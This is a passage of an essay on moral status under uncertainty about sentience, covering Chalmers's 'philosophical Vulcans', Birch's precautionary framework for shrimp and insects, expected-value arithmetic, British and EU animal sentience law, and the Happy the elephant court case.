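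The answer makes human equality depend partly on our ignorance. If someone invented a quick and reliable test of self-reflection, one reason for giving all adults the same status would disappear, yet our equality doesn't seem to depend on the lack of a test. Kagan's treatment of people with severe cognitive impairments is also troubling. He thinks some of them may have a lower status than other people, but a higher one than animals with similar minds because they could have been persons. But what someone could have been doesn't change how her pain feels, and Tooley's kitten could also have been a person if somebody had given it the injection.

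Equal consideration also has a cut-off, since only beings that can feel have interests to consider. But a being just above the cut-off has only faint pleasures and pains, so whether it falls above or below makes little difference to how we should treat it. Under the two-tier view, by contrast, a small difference between two minds can determine whether surgeons may kill one of them.

### Thought without good or bad feeling

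In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether a conscious being could have moral status without any good or bad feelings. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", named after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*, who consciously see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They are therefore sentient only in the wide sense. They can still have goals, such as advancing science or helping their families, because they judge these things to be important.

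Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a conscious being with no good or bad feelings, to avoid an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary human. He concludes that good and bad feelings aren't necessary even for full moral status. To support this, he considers humans whose joys and pains are all very slight. If they matter as much as other people, it is hard to see why removing the last trace of feeling should make a huge difference. If they matter much less, then real people with muted emotions matter less than the rest of us, which he also finds monstrous.

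Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, replies that our horror at the killing doesn't show that Vulcans have moral status. Destroying a rainforest for convenience would also be monstrous, yet a rainforest has no welfare of its own and matters because of its effects on beings that do. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan seems about as bad as killing a human even if we suppose its death affects nobody else. Smithies can reply that a conscious being may have a value of its own, as a beautiful landscape might, without anything being good or bad for it.

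Smithies argues that consciousness isn't enough for moral status, using the example of the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It sees red things and thinks "That is red", but it is indifferent to everything, including its own survival, so nothing we do could make its life go better or worse for it. The Blob is a Vulcan by definition, since it is conscious and has no good or bad feelings. Chalmers is unsure whether a simpler blob that only senses light has moral status, but he is inclined to say that any creature that consciously thinks does, and perhaps has full status.

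The Vulcans seem to matter more than the Blob because they have projects. Smithies denies that projects make this difference, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he takes no pleasure in turning radios on. The urge explains his behaviour, but it gives him no reason to act, and turning on a radio does him no good. Smithies thinks this is because Radioman takes no pleasure in the thought of doing it. Vulcans lack this pleasure too, so finishing a scientific project benefits a Vulcan no more than turning on a radio benefits Radioman.

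Chalmers objects that Vulcans, unlike Radioman, believe that their goals are worthwhile. Smithies replies that such a belief can't justify an action by itself, because it only passes along the reasons that support it. Chalmers points out that the same argument would threaten our beliefs about mathematics, which also have to start somewhere. Chalmers's reply shows that Vulcans could have reasons to pursue science, but not that success would be good *for them*, since people can have reasons to do things that don't benefit them.

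Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, distinguishes two kinds of wanting. He describes someone who leaves the last slice of a delicious pizza out of politeness. In one sense she does what she wants, since she acts on her strongest motive. But she has no enthusiasm for leaving the slice, and we would naturally say she has made a sacrifice. If getting what we want benefits us only when we want it with enthusiasm, then Vulcans don't benefit from reaching their goals. However, Mogensen thinks such enthusiasm might occur without consciousness, so his account only partly supports Smithies.

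Smithies also assumes that only a being with welfare can have moral status. A defender of Vulcans should reject this assumption. McMahan describes a person whose remaining life will contain more bad than good. She knows this and still refuses to let anyone kill her. A painless death might not harm her, but killing her would wrong her, because she has made a decision about her own life. A Vulcan that understands what death is and asks us to spare it has made a similar decision. If we owe the woman respect for her refusal, and not only concern for her feelings, it is hard to see why we could ignore the Vulcan's refusal. This argument does not apply to the Blob, which never refuses anything.

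Chalmers tentatively proposes that consciousness of any kind gives a being partial moral status, and that conscious thought gives it full status. He says neither claim is obvious. In his view, whether consciousness is enough without good or bad feelings matters little for animals, because any animal that is conscious at all probably has such feelings. He thinks the question could matter more for AI systems, which might become able to think consciously before they could suffer.

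Under Chalmers's proposal, a being could have full status without self-reflection, because it can think consciously about the weather or numbers without thinking about itself. The proposal might even give full status to the hen, who would meet the condition if she consciously thinks that the trough is empty. Chalmers acknowledges that evidence of conscious thought in animals would be a challenge, and says he might need to add further conditions for full status. Self-reflection is an obvious candidate, but requiring it would exclude newborn babies along with the hen.

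## Where to draw the line when sentience is uncertain

People who agree that sentience is enough for moral consideration, and that self-reflection at most strengthens the claims of a being that already counts, can still disagree about a shrimp, because nobody knows whether a shrimp feels anything. They need a rule for how to treat it while that remains uncertain.

The hen is a much easier case, but even she is not beyond all doubt. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, sorts the serious scientific views about what sentience needs into five, from the narrowest to the widest:

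1. It needs brain mechanisms that only primates have.
2. It needs the mammalian neocortex.
3. It needs the neocortex or something that does similar work, such as the forebrain of a bird.
4. Midbrain mechanisms that all vertebrates share are enough.
5. Midbrain mechanisms are enough, and so are structures that do similar work in other animals, such as the central complex of an insect's brain.

The two narrowest views imply that hens feel nothing. Birch doesn't choose among the five views. He thinks each has enough evidence to deserve attention in serious decisions, and that more extreme views do not. For example, he sets aside the view that feeling requires language, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe vivid experiences from that time.

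### Waiting, taking precautions and weighing

The simplest rule is to treat an animal as unfeeling until there is strong proof that it feels. This spares people the burden of protecting creatures that may feel nothing, but an animal that does feel goes on suffering while people wait. They will never be certain, since we can't be certain even that other people feel.

Birch gives a human example of the danger. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she reported she had tried to hold her breath to get away from the pain.

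A precautionary rule requires less evidence of sentience. Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, adapted a principle from environmental policy, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. In his version, an order of animals, such as the 300 or so species of octopus, counts as sentient for legal purposes if sound experiments find at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. Lawmakers should then aim to protect every order that meets this standard. They should choose the most cost-effective ways to prevent the animals' suffering, without asking whether preventing it is worthwhile compared with their other goals.

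A single indicator of sentience is a low bar for protection, and after criticism Birch (2017), in *Refining the precautionary framework*, allowed that it may sometimes call for urgent research instead of immediate protection. In his 2024 book, he calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. An "investigation priority" does not yet meet this standard but might after more research, and people already affect it in ways that could call for precautions. Birch attaches no number to "realistic possibility". A scale common in the UK government reserves the phrase for probabilities of about 40 per cent or more, a threshold he thinks is too high.

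Birch would have sentience candidates protected only if a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens judged the proposed precaution proportionate. The citizens would ask whether the precaution is compatible with their shared values, reduces the risk enough, avoids unnecessary burdens, and is consistent with how they treat comparable risks. Scientists would estimate what each option would achieve, but the citizens would decide how much risk to accept, because Birch thinks nobody is an expert on that.

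The remaining rule, an expected value principle described in Sebo's *Moral Circle Explosion*, has no threshold. It multiplies the probability that a being is sentient by the amount of experience it would have if it were. An animal with a one-in-ten chance of feeling pain then counts for a tenth of what it would count for if we were sure. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, replying to Birch's 2017 paper, holds that precaution is justified because it maximises expected welfare. If he is right, a precautionary threshold is a shortcut for people who can't calculate expected welfare, and it will sometimes give a different answer from the calculation.

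### A stunning requirement for shrimp

Elwood reports an estimate that people kill between 7.6 and 76 trillion shrimp and prawns a year. He adds that most decapods die by suffocation, chilling or boiling. A bill could require shrimp farms to stun their animals electrically before killing them.

The evidence about the whiteleg shrimp, the most commercially important farmed species, is thin. Reviewers who applied the eight criteria for sentience in 2021 had high confidence that its family meets one of them, but not that it meets any of the others. The brain regions associated with learning in crabs and lobsters are tiny in whiteleg shrimp, perhaps because the species relies less on smell. One of its close relatives was among the animals that did not groom their antennae in Puri and Faulkes's experiment.

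Anyone who insists on strong proof of sentience will vote against the bill. Requiring strong proof also gives farmers no reason to find out more, since evidence of sentience could only cost them money.

Birch's 2017 rule supports the bill, because shrimp belong to the same order as crabs, which have shown several credible indicators of pain, and the evidence from crabs would cover them too. His 2024 framework supports something weaker. He counts crabs, lobsters and many shrimps as sentience candidates, including the kind of prawn that groomed its sore antennae in Elwood's experiment. But whiteleg shrimp belong to a different suborder, which he treats as an investigation priority because there is too little evidence to design precautions. He would make new farming companies apply for a licence and, where no code of good practice exists, pay for independent experts to write one. The regulator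 would commission the experts, so that companies didn't judge their own methods. The code might include stunning.

Even for crabs and lobsters, stunning might not reduce the risk enough. In an experiment Birch describes, boiling decapods alive caused intense nervous activity for up to two and a half minutes. A commercial stunner caused something like a seizure in lobsters and crayfish, then left them unresponsive for ten to sixty minutes. Crayfish that were boiled after stunning still had a nervous response, though a much weaker one. The stunner may have made the animals unconscious or only paralysed them. Birch therefore recommends destroying the brain quickly after stunning. A trained cook can do this to a lobster with a sharp knife, but it is hard to see how a farm could do it to millions of shrimp.

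To weigh the bill by probability, we need figures, and these are invented. A farm kills 10 million shrimp a year, and each suffers for two minutes if it can suffer at all. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that shrimp are sentient, that a minute of a shrimp's suffering is a hundredth as bad as a minute of a person's, and that there is an even chance that the stunner prevents it. The expected benefit is:

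10,000,000 × 2 minutes × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours a year

If stunning costs £20,000 a year, the farm pays about £120 to prevent the equivalent of an hour of human suffering. This seems a good reason to vote for the bill. If the chance of sentience is only 1 per cent, the price rises to £1,200, and the case for the bill looks doubtful.

The same money might also do more elsewhere. Suppose £20,000 could spare 1,000 lame chickens ten hours of pain each. If we are 90 per cent sure that chickens feel pain, and count an hour of their pain as a tenth of an hour of ours, the expected benefit is equal to sparing humans 900 hours of pain, at about £22 an hour. Someone who weighs pain by the probability that the animal feels it would help the chickens first, but under Birch's 2017 rule, lawmakers couldn't postpone protecting shrimp because chickens are a better use of the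 money.

The calculation can also favour protecting whiteleg shrimp on weaker evidence than Birch requires, because farms kill so many of them. Brown (2017), in *A risk assessment and phylogenetic approach*, suggested that the precautionary rule should likewise scale the risk to the number of animals involved. A price of £120 looks exact, but it rests on guesses about how likely shrimp are to be sentient and how much their suffering matters. Birch points out that we have no agreed probabilities for such cases, which is one reason he doesn't let a calculation settle the policy.

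### Insects, worms and plants

If a realistic possibility of sentience is enough for precaution, the rule may extend far beyond shrimp. In 2017, Birch rejected the broadest version, which would presume every animal sentient until proven otherwise. Hardly any research could prove otherwise, so the science would become irrelevant. The law would also have to protect the nematodes and fruit flies that medical researchers rely on. Stauffer (2017), in *Cautions about precautions*, agrees that such a presumption is extreme.

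Requiring a minimum level of evidence avoids this presumption, but the evidence keeps changing. By 2024 Birch counted all adult insects, including fruit flies, as sentience candidates. He listed insect larvae, spiders, snails and nematodes as investigation priorities.

Carruthers finds the idea of duties to invertebrates so absurd that he has called it "a serious moral perversion". He sees that a backbone can't make such a large moral difference, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that we owe anything directly to other vertebrates either. Birch reasons in the opposite direction. He is sure that we must not cause gratuitous suffering, and concludes that if an octopus or a bee might suffer, there must be limits on what we may do to it.

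These limits need not be extreme. Birch doubts that a citizens' panel would consider bans on driving or on all pesticides reasonably necessary, although both activities kill huge numbers of insects. It might stop insect farms from steaming their animals alive. The consequences stay manageable partly because the people who decide what is reasonable also benefit from driving and pesticides. Even if a panel decided after proper debate that there should be no limit on torturing octopuses, Birch would accept its verdict for public policy, though not in his private life.

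Large populations cause more trouble for the expected value principle. Sebo says that people kill quadrillions of insects a year with insecticides. Suppose they kill one quadrillion, each with a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, and that each sentient insect suffers for one minute, a ten-thousandth as badly as a human would. The expected total would still equal more than 16 million hours of human suffering a year. Sebo also gives nematodes and plants a low but non-zero chance of sentience, and thinks we may soon have to consider quintillions of beings.

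He suggests considering every being with more than a negligible chance of mattering and giving priority to those more likely to matter. This is sensible, but it still draws a line, because someone has to decide which chances are negligible.

Treating a being as sentient when it isn't can do harm too, because it can divert help from animals that do suffer. In the example, money for shrimp that feel nothing would have come at the expense of lame chickens. Sebo still thinks it is worse to treat a being that feels as a mere object. Precautions can also backfire. If farmers killed insect larvae younger because younger larvae are less likely to be sentient, they would have to kill more of them to produce the same amount of protein.

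Birch excludes plants and single-celled organisms as candidates for sentience because they have nothing like a midbrain, and nobody has produced results in plants like those that shifted opinion about octopuses. The philosopher Farhan Lakhany objects that this exclusion is not neutral. Birch says his framework takes no side on what consciousness is, and he counts biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, as a reasonable position. Yet he demands evidence that a biopsychist considers irrelevant. According to Lakhany, Birch must either extend candidacy to all life, which would give no practical guidance, or admit that he has taken a side.

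Birch does take a side to this extent, but any usable rule would probably have to. Many biopsychists could accept that their view is still too speculative to base laws on. But those who think brains and behaviour are the wrong evidence altogether have no reason to accept his framework, and he has no neutral way to persuade them.

### Is there a sharp line to find?

The philosopher Walter Veit thinks we should not try to divide animals into those that are sentient and those that are not and so fall outside our moral community. *Where Does Sentience Begin?* (Veit, 2026) returns to a 2020 article in which he and Bryce Huebner argued this. They begin with a 1646 letter in which René Descartes considered whether no animals, some animals or all animals were sentient. Descartes thought that including all of them would mean crediting oysters and sponges with feeling, and that including only some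 would mean choosing an arbitrary degree of complexity. He concluded that only humans can feel.

Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion now, but his complaint about arbitrary lines is still a serious one. If sentience fades gradually from complex animals to simple ones, it may be misleading to say that a shrimp has a one-in-ten chance of being sentient. The shrimp might definitely be sentient, but much less so than a person. In that case, people who wait for proof of sentience are asking a badly framed question. Someone who uses the expected value principle could multiply by a degree of sentience instead of a probability, with much the same arithmetic.

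This objection applies less to Birch's framework because his categories describe the state of the evidence, not where feeling begins in nature. But an animal can still fail to qualify as a sentience candidate just because nobody has studied it.

Laws have to draw clear lines even if there are none in nature. People mature gradually, but a polling clerk has to know who may vote, and a shrimp farmer has to know whether a rule about stunning applies to the animals in the tanks. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, note that recommendations are usually based on a few species but in practice often apply to a whole class of animals. They attribute this to precedent, consistency and the need for simple laws.

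### Sentience in European and British law

European law recognises animal sentience without saying which animals have it. In the European Union's *Protocol (No 33) on protection and welfare of animals* (1997), the member states described animals as sentient beings and promised to pay full regard to their welfare in certain policies. Article 13 of the treaty on the EU's functioning (European Union, 2016) requires the same regard in agriculture, fisheries, transport, the internal market, research and space because "animals are sentient beings", but it doesn't define "animals". The EU and its members must also respect national laws and customs, particularly on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. *Taking Stock of Art. 13 TFEU in EU Agriculture* describes the article as giving the EU a competence "of sorts" in animal welfare. The duty applies to governments when they make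 policy, so a farmer who starves a hen does not breach Article 13.

UFAW, a British animal welfare charity, reports in *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law* (2022) that Britain did not carry the EU's recognition of animal sentience into its own law when it left. Parliament filled the gap with the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*. The Act covers all vertebrates except humans, all cephalopods and all decapods, so the law now recognises octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient.

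The law also covers whiteleg shrimp, for a practical reason. The government wanted a single line, and Birch and his colleagues considered drawing it between the two suborders of decapods. They advised against this because officials in every department would have to apply the law, and few people outside zoology know the suborders.

The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. A minister must then respond to Parliament within three months. The Act doesn't prohibit any treatment of lobsters. Ministers may add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament agree, but *Commentary on provisions of Act* explains that they have no duty to do so.

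The actual protections are in older laws, which define animals differently. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026) compares these laws. The table shows four of them.

| Law | Hens | Octopuses | Crabs, lobsters and shrimps | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
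| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations 2015 | Yes | General rule against avoidable suffering | General rule against avoidable suffering | General rule against avoidable suffering |

The Animal Welfare Act would protect the hen from her keeper, since an animal's needs under it include a suitable diet and protection from pain and injury. Someone who starved a captive octopus would not break this law. A scientist needs a licence for a painful experiment on an octopus but not for the same experiment on a lobster. The rule against avoidable suffering at slaughter covers invertebrates, but there is no official guidance on what counts as avoidable for them.

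The Animal Sentience Committee wants the older laws to adopt the 2022 definition, because it believes that sentient animals should receive equivalent protection no matter how people use them. Its opinion (Meredith and Hawkins, 2026) is not a formal report under the Act, so the government does not have to respond.

### The declaration and the open letter

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals sent an open letter to two ministers at the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. Veit (2026) reproduces the letter in *Breaking News* and explains why he signed it. The signatories support the committee's call for consistent definitions and ask for a clear process to decide when new evidence should lead the government to consider adding animals to the 2022 Act. No standing process exists at present, which matters most for insects because companies already farm them for food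 and animal feed.

The open letter cites the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which nearly 600 academics have signed. The declaration holds that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in insects, and that ignoring this would be "irresponsible" in decisions that affect them. The letter describes this as a possibility of sentience. But consciousness is sentience only in the wide sense of having any experience at all, so the declaration alone doesn't establish a realistic possibility that insects suffer.

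Signing the letter is consistent with Veit's rejection of a sharp line. A review process would let Parliament move the legal line as evidence comes in, without anyone claiming to have found a boundary in nature. But the reviewers would need a rule for deciding how much evidence is enough, because a government that insisted on strong proof could review the evidence and never add an insect. The letter does not propose a rule, though it quotes words from the declaration that are close to Birch's test.

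### The case of Happy the elephant

None of these laws makes protection depend on self-awareness, but lawyers relied on it in a New York case about Happy, the elephant that passed the mirror test. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted to move her from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. It asked the courts for habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, and argued that Happy was a self-aware, autonomous being with a right to liberty.

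In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to grant habeas corpus to an elephant. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and that any change was up to the legislature. It also connected legal personhood with the ability to take on duties, much as Cohen does with rights. The dissenting judges pointed out that courts had once used habeas corpus to free slaves and other people whom the law did not treat as full persons.

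The dispute over Happy the elephant was about whether she was a legal person with a right to be free, so nobody needed to settle whether she could suffer. Animal welfare law could protect her from cruelty without making her a legal person. Her lawyers argued that her self-awareness entitled her to more than that protection, and they lost. In the same year, Britain recognised lobsters as sentient without asking whether they were self-aware.
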